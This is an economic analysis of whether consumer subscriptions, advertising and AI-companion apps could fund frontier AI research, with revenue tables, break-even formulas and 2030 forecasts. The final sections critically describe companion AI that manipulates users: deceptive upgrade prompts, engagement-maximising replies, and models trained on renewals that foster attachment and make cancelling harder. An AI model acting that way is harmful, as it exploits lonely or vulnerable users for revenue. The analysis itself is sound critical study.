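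The average payment seems to have held up better than forecast. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for the data company PitchBook, puts OpenAI's paying subscribers at 55 million at the end of March. If consumers supplied 60% of first-quarter revenue, each subscriber brought in about $21 a month. In the third quarter the figure was about $18, excluding advertising, whereas the forecast implied $6 to $9 across Go and Plus. Perhaps fewer people than expected moved to the cheaper plan, or Pro subscribers made up for those who did. The comparison is rough because the counts of paying users may include some business accounts.

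Subscribers also leave, and Rolfes puts churn at 41% a year. With 100 million subscribers, OpenAI would have to win about 41 million new ones each year to stay the same size, so a consumer-only laboratory couldn't easily give up marketing.

### The sum

How much would be left for research if OpenAI kept its consumer business and lost all its business customers? The answer depends on these assumptions:

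- **Revenue.** Consumers paid $5 billion in the third quarter, or $20 billion a year. Half of the September run rate would be $25 billion, which is the optimistic figure.
- **The cost of serving users.** The central case uses the 43% gross margin in OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. The pessimistic case uses 25% and the optimistic case 60%.
- **Marketing.** OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025. The pessimistic case charges all of it to consumers, the central case about two-thirds and the optimistic case half.
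- **Other costs.** The sum leaves out administration, which cost OpenAI $1.6 billion in 2025.

| $ billion a year | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer revenue | 20.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Serving paying and free users | 15.0 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Marketing | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Left for R&D** | **−1.0** | **4.6** | **12.0** |
| Share of a $20 billion R&D budget | none | 23% | 60% |
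| Share of a $45 billion R&D budget | none | 10% | 27% |

Nearly all ChatGPT users pay nothing, and the cost of serving them belongs on the consumer side. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the company's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, and Rolfes estimates that free users account for about $2.9 billion. If consumers brought in two-thirds of revenue that year, or $8.7 billion, and caused two-thirds of the other inference costs, then serving all consumers, including free users, would have cost $6.6 billion, for a margin of about 24%.

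The optimistic margin comes from a projection, also in Sacra, that inference will cost $14.1 billion in 2026. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion, so inference would take 40% of it. The projection may be out of date because business use has grown so fast.

It is also unclear where OpenAI records the cost of free use. Sacra gives a gross margin of 33%, ten points below the audited figure. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* similarly sets $4 billion of inference costs against $6 billion of revenue, and it excludes free users' computing from its marketing estimate. OpenAI may count some of that computing as marketing. Zitron found $527 million of payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing in the audited accounts, and these could be for free users' computing. The category doesn't affect the calculation here as long as it counts the cost once.

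When each assumption in the central case is changed on its own, raising revenue to $25 billion adds about $2 billion for research, cutting marketing from $6 billion to $3 billion adds $3 billion, and raising the margin from 25% to 60% adds $7 billion. The cost of serving users is therefore the most important of the consumer business's own figures.

The choice of R&D budget matters even more. OpenAI probably spends $40 billion to $50 billion a year on R&D, about twice its consumer revenue. Even if running chats and marketing cost nothing, consumers couldn't pay for that R&D. A $20 billion budget, the low estimate for a leading laboratory, is more attainable, but it would still take all of the current consumer revenue.

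The $4.6 billion in the central case could pay for two frontier training runs at about $2 billion each, but not for the experiments behind them. It is also several times the R&D budget of a developer like MiniMax. A consumer-only OpenAI could therefore keep making good models for a long time but would probably fall behind laboratories that still had business customers.

Consumer revenue is also growing quickly. At 20% a quarter, it would double in a year, and at the central margin it could support a $20 billion R&D budget in about a year and a half. But the leading laboratories' budgets have been growing faster than that, so by then a leading laboratory would need more than $20 billion.

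Rolfes is much more pessimistic, estimating that OpenAI would need about $80 a month from each paying user to break even, four times the price of Plus. The estimate divides all of OpenAI's spending, including research, among its subscribers. It is a fair measure of how far the company was from profit in early 2026, but it greatly overstates the cost of serving a subscriber. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI's computing margins on paying accounts were better than Anthropic's. As at Character.AI, the high cost of serving users comes mainly from free users.

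### What advertising could add

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that their annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar said it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30. The last figure may be a seasonal peak. If sales rose fairly steadily between these dates, advertising will bring in a little under $1 billion in 2026, well short of the $2.5 billion OpenAI projected.

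Advertising already offsets much of the cost of ChatGPT's free users and could soon cover all of it, which Character.AI never managed. Rolfes estimates that each free user costs OpenAI about $3.20 a year. At the $2 billion rate, advertising brings in about $1.80 a year for each of the 1.1 billion free users, or a bit less because some of that revenue comes from showing advertisements to Go subscribers.

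Advertising would have to earn much more to fund research, though. When Google's advertising revenue reached $100 billion a year, it had at least 4.3 billion monthly users, according to Rolfes, or about $23 per user. Meta earned about $30 per user when it reached the same mark. If ChatGPT's free users brought in that much, advertising would add $25 billion to $33 billion a year. OpenAI already pays to serve these users, so most of the extra money could go to research. Together with the money left over from subscriptions, it would easily cover a $20 billion R&D budget, but it still wouldn't cover OpenAI's actual R&D budget.

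Combining all consumer revenue, including advertising, is the most plausible way for consumers to pay for frontier AI. OpenAI projects $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030, but Rolfes points out that Google needed about 17 years to reach that level and Meta about 15. Users in poorer countries are worth less to advertisers, and a conversation may have less room for advertisements than a social feed. However, OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers by October. Some investors interviewed for *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) thought OpenAI's consumer brand could eventually give it higher margins than Anthropic.

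### How much of this is companionship?

Most conversations with general assistants aren't about companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, used automated classifiers to sort more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up more than three-quarters.

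The same study found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work, a figure that Sacra repeats. These messages include recipes, homework and questions about a rash, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is mainly for company or fun, though people sometimes read it that way.

Anthropic found something similar in its 2025 study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship. Of about 4.5 million conversations, 2.9% were emotional or personal, mostly requests for advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

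OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, has very different data. In a late 2025 study with Andreessen Horowitz, it reported that role-play took about 52% of the tokens its customers used on open-weight models. These customers include makers of role-play apps and hobbyists who want models with fewer restrictions, so they don't represent ordinary assistant users. Programming took the largest share of tokens across all models, including closed ones.

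The results also depend on the unit of measurement. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, Anthropic counted conversations and OpenRouter counted tokens. A long role-play counts as one conversation but may contain hundreds of messages, and its share of tokens is even larger because its history keeps growing.

Suppose a subscriber asks ChatGPT 30 separate work questions a day, spending a minute on each, then spends an hour in the evening exchanging 20 long messages with a fictional character. The role-play takes up:

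- 3% of conversations (1 of 31)
- 40% of messages (20 of 50)
- 67% of the time (60 of 90 minutes)

None of these figures shows whether the person would cancel without the character. If they pay for file uploads they need at work and would use the free plan in the evening, companionship accounts for none of the $20. A very lonely user who talks all day on the free plan greatly raises every measure of use but brings in only a little advertising money.

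Some people pay for a particular conversational partner. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained about losing its warmer style that the company quickly brought it back for paying subscribers. The episode doesn't show how many would have cancelled their subscriptions.

A range for companionship revenue at OpenAI therefore depends on the rule for dividing up the $20 billion:

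| Rule | Share | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, using Anthropic's figure for companionship and role-play | Under 0.5% | Under $0.1 billion |
| Messages, using ChatGPT's figures for relationships, reflection, games and role-play | 2.3% | About $0.5 billion |
| Users who treat ChatGPT as a social and emotional companion, from earlier studies | About 20% | About $4 billion |

The last row assumes that these users pay as much as everyone else and subscribe only for companionship, which can't be true of all of them. A figure between $0.5 billion and $2 billion seems more likely. The free plan already offers a lot of conversation, and the paid plans mostly add things like more files, more images and faster answers. Companionship also brings in less than a proportional share of advertising revenue, because OpenAI doesn't place ads near sensitive topics such as mental health.

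Entertainment would also add some revenue. ChatGPT users generate 1.5 billion images a week, according to Sacra, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many are for amusement.

Even the $4 billion figure would leave only about $1.7 billion after serving costs at the central margin. Companionship inside ChatGPT may well be worth as much as the whole companion app market, but other uses bring in most of the consumer revenue.

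### Anthropic depends on businesses

Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. More than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" (individuals who buy professional tools) each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus never mentions advertising, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

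If the other 20% of Anthropic's revenue came from individuals, it would have been about $3.4 billion in the third quarter, or $13.6 billion a year. That would be two-thirds of OpenAI's consumer revenue, from a far smaller audience. The estimate is probably too high, because the 80% figure predates the latest jump in sales. Many of Anthropic's individual customers are also likely to be programmers buying a work tool. The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

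Business users bring in more revenue per person than consumers. Even office workers who don't write code cost their employers an average of up to $75 a month on Anthropic's enterprise plan, while ChatGPT's paying users bring in about $18 a month. Anthropic comes close to covering frontier costs with a fairly small consumer audience, but it would have little chance of doing so without business customers.

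### Google and Meta use advertising from other products

Google and Meta already pay for frontier-scale research mostly with advertising revenue, which depends on consumers. In 2024 Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising, nearly all of its revenue, and spent about $44 billion on R&D. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $265 billion from advertising and spent about $49 billion on R&D. These R&D budgets cover much more than AI, but the figures show that advertising to consumers can bring in enough to fund a leading AI lab.

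Google and Meta could probably stay at the frontier without selling any AI to businesses, but they would have to subsidize their assistants with revenue from ads shown alongside search results, videos and friends' photos.

That could change if people move from search engines and social feeds to assistants. Advertisers might follow them, and the advertising money from other products that now supports Google's AI would then become revenue from its assistant or from ChatGPT. OpenAI would need this kind of shift to reach its advertising forecast.

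### xAI and its companions

xAI is the only leading laboratory that has put companion characters at the centre of a consumer launch, but it hasn't published what Grok's companions have earned. Rolfes puts xAI's annual revenue at $3.2 billion in mid-2026, which probably includes money from the social network X as well as Grok.

Even if companions had brought in all of xAI's annual revenue, it would cover less than a sixth of a $20 billion R&D budget. Rolfes's ratio of revenue to equity raised implies that xAI had raised roughly $45 billion from investors, about $14 for every dollar of annual revenue.

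xAI is now part of SpaceX and reports its results within that company, which also earns money from rockets and the satellite internet service Starlink. This gives it another possible source of money besides business customers, but it also makes it harder to tell what consumers contribute. Grok's companions may have helped to sell subscriptions. So far there's no evidence that they paid for more than a small part of the models behind them.

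## How large would companionship have to become?

Spending on companion apps would have to grow about 45-fold to support one leading laboratory, even on fairly generous assumptions. Users and advertisers now spend about $800 million a year on the apps, and developers keep roughly $670 million of it after store fees.

| What the money would have to cover | Cost | Companion apps' net revenue as a share |
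|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run | $2 billion | About a third |
| A leading laboratory's R&D for a year | $20–50 billion | 1% to 3% |
| A follower's spending for a year | $0.6–1.5 billion | 45% to 110% |

These percentages overstate how much companionship revenue could contribute to frontier AI, because several hundred apps share the $670 million and have to pay for inference out of it. Companionship inside ChatGPT is probably worth another $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Including it would raise the total to $2.7 billion at most, or about 13% of the smallest budget among the leading labs.

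### The break-even formula

The number of paying users a laboratory needs is:

N = F / (12p(1 − s) − k)

F is yearly R&D spending, p is the monthly price, and s is the fraction of the price that the store keeps. A subscriber pays 12p a year, and the store passes on 12p(1 − s). k is the yearly cost of serving one subscriber plus that subscriber's share of the cost of free users. The denominator is therefore what each subscriber contributes to R&D per year.

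Suppose F is $19 billion, about what OpenAI spent in 2025, and the store takes 30%.

- At $10 a month, the company receives $84 a year from each payer. If k is $24, $60 is left for research, and the laboratory needs about 317 million payers.
- At $30 a month, it receives $252. If k is $60, $192 is left, and it needs about 99 million.

The second case therefore needs a companion company with as many payers as ChatGPT, each paying considerably more than the $18 a month ChatGPT earns per payer. The first case needs three times as many payers, or 317 million. If 8.5% of users paid, as at ChatGPT, the company would need 3.7 billion users.

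At OpenAI's probable current R&D spending of about $45 billion, the two cases require 750 million and 234 million payers.

A follower needs far fewer:

| Monthly price | Store or payment fee | k | Payers needed for $19 billion | Payers needed by a follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | $12 | 264 million | 8–21 million |
| $10 | 30% | $24 | 317 million | 10–25 million |
| $10 | 30% | $48 | 528 million | 17–42 million |
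| $10 | 5% (web) | $24 | 211 million | 7–17 million |
| $30 | 30% | $60 | 99 million | 3–8 million |
| $30 | 30% | $120 | 144 million | 5–11 million |
| $30 | 5% (web) | $60 | 67 million | 2–5 million |

The 5% for web payments is an assumption about what a payment processor might charge. Moving payments out of the app stores reduces the number of payers needed by about a third in both cases. Match Group, which owns Tinder, has done this and, in remarks carried by Intrinsic Alpha, gave its alternative payments programme part of the credit for beating its 2025 margin target.

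### Free users can make break-even impossible

A k of $24 is optimistic. Character.AI had about 42 free users for every subscriber in August 2026, and it lost about $3.80 a year on each free user after advertising, or $159 per subscriber. If the subscriber's own chats cost $35 a year, k was about $194, far more than the $84 a year that a $10 monthly subscription brings in through Apple's store. At that price and with that mix of users, the company would lose more as it grew, so no number of subscribers would be enough. At $30 a month, it would need 328 million subscribers.

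Cheaper computing would help a lot at first. If it cost a third as much and advertising revenue held up, ads would cover the cost of serving Character.AI's free users, and k would be no more than about $12. Further savings would help little. Even if serving everybody cost nothing, a $10-a-month app with a 30% store fee would need 226 million payers to raise $19 billion a year.

Marketing costs also belong in k. If 41% of subscribers leave each year, as PitchBook estimates for ChatGPT, and each replacement costs $30 to win, marketing adds about $12 to k and raises the number of payers needed in the first case from 317 million to almost 400 million.

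### What people already pay for

In both main cases, users would spend $36 billion to $38 billion a year. That is more than a fifth of the $167 billion people spent in all mobile apps in 2025, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026). The $167 billion excludes advertising and China's own Android stores (*AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, 2026).

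| Market or company | Yearly spending or revenue | Share of the $38 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile games | $81.8 billion (2025) | 215% |
| Netflix | $39 billion (2024) | 103% |
| Social media apps, including gifts on live streams | $12.9 billion (2025) | 34% |
| OnlyFans | $7.8 billion (2025) | 21% |
| Match Group | $3.5 billion (2025) | 9% |
| Companion apps | About $0.8 billion (2026) | 2% |

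The $81.8 billion spent on mobile games, a figure from Sensor Tower data summarised by Dubach, shows that people will spend this much on amusement on a phone. But that money goes to thousands of games, and the market has stopped growing. Spending peaked in 2021, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 4.5% lower than a year earlier (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *App Store-Umsätze*).

Netflix is the closest match to the $10 case. It reported about 300 million paid memberships at the end of 2024 and spends around $17 billion a year on films and programmes, so one entertainment company can support fixed costs as large as OpenAI's R&D in 2025. But Netflix has an advantage over a companion company because each extra viewer adds very little to its costs.

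Live-stream gifts are perhaps closer to companionship, since viewers pay partly for a performer's attention. EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025* puts in-app revenue for all social media at $12.9 billion, only some of it from gifts. Chinese apps earn much of their gift revenue outside the stores Sensor Tower tracks. Kuaishou alone reported about 37 billion yuan ($5 billion) in live-streaming revenue for 2024.

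OnlyFans sells personal attention more directly, and most of its money comes from pornography. According to Sacra's *OnlyFans*, fans paid about $7.8 billion in 2025, of which the company kept $1.55 billion. Most of the rest went to performers. An AI company that captured all of these sales would have no performers to pay, leaving it several times as much money for research, but even the whole $7.8 billion would cover only about 40% of a $19 billion budget. Eastern Eye's *OnlyFans made £513m in dividends for its owner before he died* (2026) reports that the site has 132 million paying subscribers. If that's right, they pay an average of $59 a year, about half the price in the $10 case.

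Dating apps are the least encouraging comparison. Match Group, the largest dating company, had 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, and they paid an average of $21.19 a month, according to FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). The $30 case requires seven times as many people. But Match Group's operating profit is running at about $1.1 billion a year, so an equally profitable companion business could fund a follower.

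### Heavy spenders

Most people who play free mobile games never buy anything. In early 2014 the analytics firm Swrve found that 1.5% of players paid in a given month, and that a tenth of those payers, or about one player in 700, supplied half the revenue. The figures are old, and the share varies from game to game, but the industry still depends on heavy spenders, whom it calls "whales".

The top 10% of spenders already account for roughly half of the American consumer AI spending that Moore examined. They mostly buy tools for programming, office work and creative projects, so their spending doesn't show that many people would spend heavily on a companion.

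If a companion laboratory's revenue were as concentrated, the averages in the formula would conceal very different payments:

| | Top tenth of payers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $10 case | 32 million people at $50 a month | 285 million at about $5.60 |
| $30 case | 10 million people at $150 a month | 89 million at about $17 |

This makes the required numbers somewhat more believable, since most payers would need to spend much less than the average, but it also makes the laboratory fragile. In the $10 case, if everyone in the top tenth had been paying $50 a month, a spending limit of $30 would remove about $7.6 billion of revenue, a fifth of the total. A model change that upset a few million devoted users could reduce revenue by a similar amount.

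Heavy spenders may also be less profitable in companionship than in games. A virtual sword costs nothing to supply, but someone who pays for unlimited conversation may well use it, and each reply costs money to generate. Gifts and outfits for a character are cheaper to provide. A more serious worry is that the people most willing to pay $150 a month for company may be very lonely or unable to afford it, although some would be enthusiasts with money to spare.

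### The case for fast growth

The market is young and still growing quickly. Of the 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025, 128 had launched that year, according to Appetizer Mobile (2025). Revenue is growing much faster than the number of users, according to Sensor Tower, which Ma takes as a sign that demand is turning into payment. Worldwide time spent on the apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and about 130 of them added new AI features, according to DatingNews. Total use of AI apps outside China dipped in July, but companion and character apps still made up more than half of the list of fastest-growing apps in *7月海外AI应用市场分析*.

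Some of this growth may not bring in much money. Hours in the United States rose only 22% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so a large part of the worldwide increase probably came from countries where people pay less.

Young people are another reason to expect growth. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. They might keep using them once they earn their own money, but for now they have little to spend, and Character.AI no longer lets them hold open-ended chats.

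Better products could raise the price. Someone who won't pay $10 a month for a text companion might pay $20 for one with a convincing voice and face, but voice and video also raise k. If the price doubled to $20 and k rose from $24 to $100, the company would still need 279 million payers, not many fewer than before.

Robots and wearable devices could bring in larger payments, but much of the price would cover the hardware. A $300 device with a 20% margin contributes $60 once, while a subscriber in the $10 case contributes that much every year. Sales data seem too limited to show whether many people want these devices.

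Demand may be clearest for adult products. Fanvue, an OnlyFans rival with looser rules on AI-generated content, reached an estimated $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, according to Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026).

### The case against

Free assistants are probably the biggest obstacle. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* surveyed 110 companion platforms and concluded that relationships with general assistants still dominate. Someone who wants to talk about a bad day can do it in ChatGPT without paying or downloading another app. Few people pay for the assistants either. Moore found that only 4.5% of American consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Companion apps can offer stronger characters and looser content rules, but companies that own assistants can add similar characters, as xAI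 did, and may loosen their own rules.

High churn makes a very large base of paying users hard to sustain. At ChatGPT's churn rate, a company with 317 million paying users would have to replace 130 million of them every year, which is more than ChatGPT's total number of paying users.

Stigma affects investors as well as users. OnlyFans made a pre-tax profit of $684 million in 2024, yet its owner struggled to sell it. By early 2026 a proposed sale valued it at $5.5 billion, down from a target of $8 billion, according to European Business Magazine (2026). The lower figure is only eight times its 2024 profit, whereas Kling, which Kuaishou still subsidises, attracted investment at 36 times its revenue. A companion laboratory with a reputation similar to that of OnlyFans might find it expensive to raise the money it needs before it has revenue.

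Banks and card companies can also restrict what an adult business sells. OnlyFans announced in August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit material, blamed its banks, and reversed the decision within a week. Companies that leave the app stores to avoid a 30% fee become more dependent on banks and card companies. Selling adult products on the web is therefore riskier than the web rows in the break-even table show.

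### Forecasts for 2030

The most useful optimistic forecast is from the investment firm ARK Invest, whose *Is AI Companionship The Next Frontier In Digital Entertainment?* (2024) puts 2030 revenue at $70 billion in its base case and $150 billion in its optimistic case. The article calls this a "five-fold" increase from $30 million, but either figure would be more than a 2,000-fold increase.

ARK multiplies three estimates. It assumes that:

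- companion apps will have three billion users by 2030, because adoption will follow the curves of social media and online games
- the average user will spend about as much time on them as people spend on Roblox, a popular gaming platform, for a total of 700 billion hours a year
- the apps will earn 10 cents an hour, mostly from advertising and small purchases instead of subscriptions

The price is the most believable of the three. American users may already be paying 8 to 21 cents an hour through app stores, although Character.AI earned only about 2 cents. The number of hours is much harder to accept. People spent 48 billion hours in AI apps of every kind in 2025, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, and nearly 2.5 trillion on social media, according to Sensor Tower. Companions would need almost 15 times the total for AI apps, or more than a quarter of the total for social media. ARK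 reaches its number by assuming that billions of new users will be nearly as keen as the early enthusiasts.

ARK also draws on the history of video games, which moved from text to graphics and attracted a mass audience. But by its own figures, game revenue grew only fivefold between 1975 and 2000, or about 7% a year.

ARK's forecast hasn't failed so far. Spending of $800 million in 2026 is above the path implied by $30 million tripling every year from 2024, partly because its starting figure was too low. But spending would have to triple every year from now on to reach $70 billion by 2030, and it has grown about 2.3-fold a year since early 2023.

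If ARK were right, companionship could pay for a frontier laboratory at today's costs. Serving 700 billion hours at Character.AI's probable cost of 3 cents an hour would take about $20 billion of the $70 billion. The remaining $50 billion could support at least one laboratory if a single company captured most of the market.

Grand View Research predicts a similar total, $140.8 billion by 2030, in a summary on Nasscom Community. The forecast starts from $28.19 billion in 2024, more than seven times OpenAI's revenue that year. The list of companies on GII includes IBM and Zoom, so this market evidently includes a lot of workplace software.

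At the other extreme, in a forecast listed by GII Research, AI companionship reaches only $0.7 billion in 2030, growing 36.8% a year. App-store sales alone are already close to that, so the forecast can be right only if it defines the market much more narrowly. A stronger sceptical argument is that companion apps will level off at around Match Group's revenue of $3.5 billion, because many people will try them but relatively few will keep paying.

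If spending on companion apps grows 2-fold to 2.3-fold a year, it will reach $13 billion to $22 billion in 2030. At the faster rate it would pass $36 billion in 2031, but that would be enough only if R&D costs stayed at OpenAI's 2025 level. If leading R&D budgets grew 50% a year, far more slowly than they have recently, companion spending would take about nine years to catch up. It would then have to be about $1.4 trillion a year, more than twice ARK's figure of $610 billion for all comparable markets in 2024.

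## How does each way of charging change what a company wants from its model?

A company has to do different things to earn advertising revenue than to earn subscription revenue. If companionship ever grew large enough to fund a frontier laboratory, what the laboratory wanted from its model would depend on how it made its money.

### Profit per user

Before research, marketing and other fixed costs, a companion company's yearly profit on one user is roughly:

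S × M + (A + G − C) × H

S is the monthly subscription after store fees, M is the number of months the person subscribes that year, and H is their hours of conversation. A is advertising revenue per hour, G is revenue per hour from paid messages and gifts, and C is the inference cost per hour. One more hour of conversation therefore adds A + G − C, plus the value of any resulting change in M.

With a flat fee alone, A and G are zero, so an extra hour only adds cost unless it keeps the person subscribed for longer. If a $10 monthly subscription leaves the developer $7, and computing costs 3 cents an hour, as it probably does at Character.AI, someone who talks for an hour a day costs $11 a year to serve. A second daily hour costs another $11, which the company loses unless that hour keeps them subscribed for at least a month and a half longer. The most profitable subscriber therefore pays all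 year and seldom chats. Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue* makes the same point about ChatGPT, where heavy and light users often pay the same $20, and compares the business to Netflix.

People who never open an app eventually cancel, so the company needs subscribers to use it at least sometimes. But long sessions don't guarantee long subscriptions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps that have high long-run churn despite sessions as long as those on gaming platforms.

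Charging per message gives a company a much stronger reason to prolong conversations. At Character.AI's 2026 rate of about 4,300 queries per dollar of computing, a reply costs about a fortieth of a cent. An app that sold messages at one cent each would make money on every one, even after a 30% store fee. The price also discourages users from continuing, but an in-app currency weakens that effect because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, it obscures how much real money they have spent.

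G also varies within a conversation. Someone is more likely to pay for another message halfway through a quarrel or a confession than during a chat about the weather. The company gains by asking for money at those moments, and by having a model that produces more of them. When the researchers tested the companion app Paradot, it told the user that it was creating memories, then offered an upgrade when the user tried to see them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns". Sales of gifts for a character depend even more on the user's feelings, since the gifts cost almost nothing to supply and have value only because the user cares about the character.

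### When advertising starts to reward longer conversations

Advertising revenue grows with use, but so do computing costs. In August 2026, Character.AI took in $2.5 million from advertising, while computing cost about $7.0 million a month. An hour of use funded only by advertising therefore lost money on average. The table assumes 240 million hours of use a month, the more realistic estimate, and holds both use and advertising revenue constant.

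| Monthly computing bill | Computing per hour | Advertising per hour | Yearly result for a free user who talks two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.0 million (2026 average) | 2.9 cents | 1.0 cent | −$14 |
| $3.5 million (half) | 1.5 cents | 1.0 cent | −$3 |
| $2.3 million (a third) | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent | +$0.50 |
| $0.5 million (a thirteenth) | 0.2 cents | 1.0 cent | +$6 |

The company saves money when free users talk less, until the bill falls below $2.5 million, a little over a third of its 2026 level. After that, it earns more when they talk more, even if its values and staff stay the same.

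This could happen quickly. It would take about five months if computing costs fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, or about 11 months at the slower estimate of 3.2-fold a year. Character.AI's own recent progress in cutting these costs looks much slower, but its advertising was growing fast. Rijo reports that monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025, and that the company agreed new revenue-sharing terms with a large advertising provider in March 2026. If revenue had kept growing at that pace, it would have caught up with the computing bill in about eight months, even if computing got no cheaper. Some of the growth probably came from showing more advertisements per hour, though, which can't continue for long without driving people away.

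In 2026, Character.AI tightened its limits on free use while adding advertisements. This fits the formula for a company that loses money on each free hour, though Character.AI may also have wanted to push free users into subscribing.

These figures are averages, and the incentive depends on what the next hour costs and earns. The two can be quite different:

- A company rents enough servers for its busiest hours. An extra conversation at four in the morning may use a chip that would otherwise sit idle, so it costs almost nothing. For those hours the incentive may already have reversed.
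- An hour added to the end of a long chat can cost more than average, because the model has more history to process.
- Advertising doesn't always grow with time. An app such as HiWaifu, which shows one at the start of every chat, gains more from several short chats than from one long one. Advertisers may also pay less to reach the same person for the tenth time in an evening.
- The computing bill covers more than chatting, so a free user's hour costs somewhat less than 2.9 cents.

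The accounts therefore show that advertising didn't cover the cost of the service, but they can't show that Character.AI lost money on every extra hour of use.

A company could also respond to cheaper computing by improving its replies instead of lengthening conversations. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. When quality becomes cheaper to provide, the company offers better service and shows some users fewer advertisements. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because better service makes the remaining advertisements more valuable.

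That last step is an assumption of the model, and it matters for frontier research. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a rise in advertising revenue leads a platform to invest less in quality and serve more people. A lab in that position would prefer a cheap, adequate model to a frontier one. So whether advertising pays for better models depends partly on whether a better model sells more advertising. That seems likely for an assistant that recommends products, but less likely for a character in a fantasy story.

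Most companies sell several plans, which can give them a reason to make the cheaper ones worse. In Ji and colleagues' model, adding advertising can bring useful service to people who would otherwise get none, but it makes the middle plans worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium subscribers then have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. A companion app could make its cheaper plan worse by giving the characters a short memory.

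### What people choose and what they would want

Hours, purchases and renewals record what people did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why relying on such records can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

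The paper's model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to whatever has just appeared, and if it likes the item, the person goes on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self has no interest in doing so. It also decides whether to open the app, based on how a typical visit turns out. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

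The outcome depends on four quantities. In a companion app, v would be the value of a message to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each message, q is the chance that the reflective self is still interested, and p is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

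- messages per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five messages on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Messages per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

In this example, sessions double in length as the replies become more moreish, meaning they leave the user wanting another. Sessions are longest when the user's benefit has fallen to zero, and with slightly more moreish replies the user would quit. A company that tracks only session length can't detect the problem, because better replies also make sessions longer.

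Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. A companion would do the second if it stretched three messages' worth of useful advice over 20.

Their argument allows that some engaging products are good for users. When content is what they call "salad", meaning that little of it is moreish and most of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit. A company can partly find out which kind of content it has by asking users how long they meant to stay, or by checking whether they are more or less satisfied after longer sessions. It shouldn't simply minimise regret, because there would be no regret if nobody used the app.

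The model is an imperfect fit for companionship because it assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out and that one item has no effect on the next. A relationship with a character builds up over months, and people may be poor judges of where it is heading.

### Attachment lowers churn without anybody planning it

Suppose a company tests two versions of a character for three months and keeps the one that loses fewer subscribers. One version remembers the name of the user's sister and asks how yesterday's interview went. It wins because users grow fonder of it, and because cancelling would mean losing a character that knows them and months of shared history they can't take to a rival app. This version is largely a better product, and the staff may see it only as that. If they also train the model on renewals, they may build into the model itself a tendency to encourage attachment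 that makes cancelling harder.

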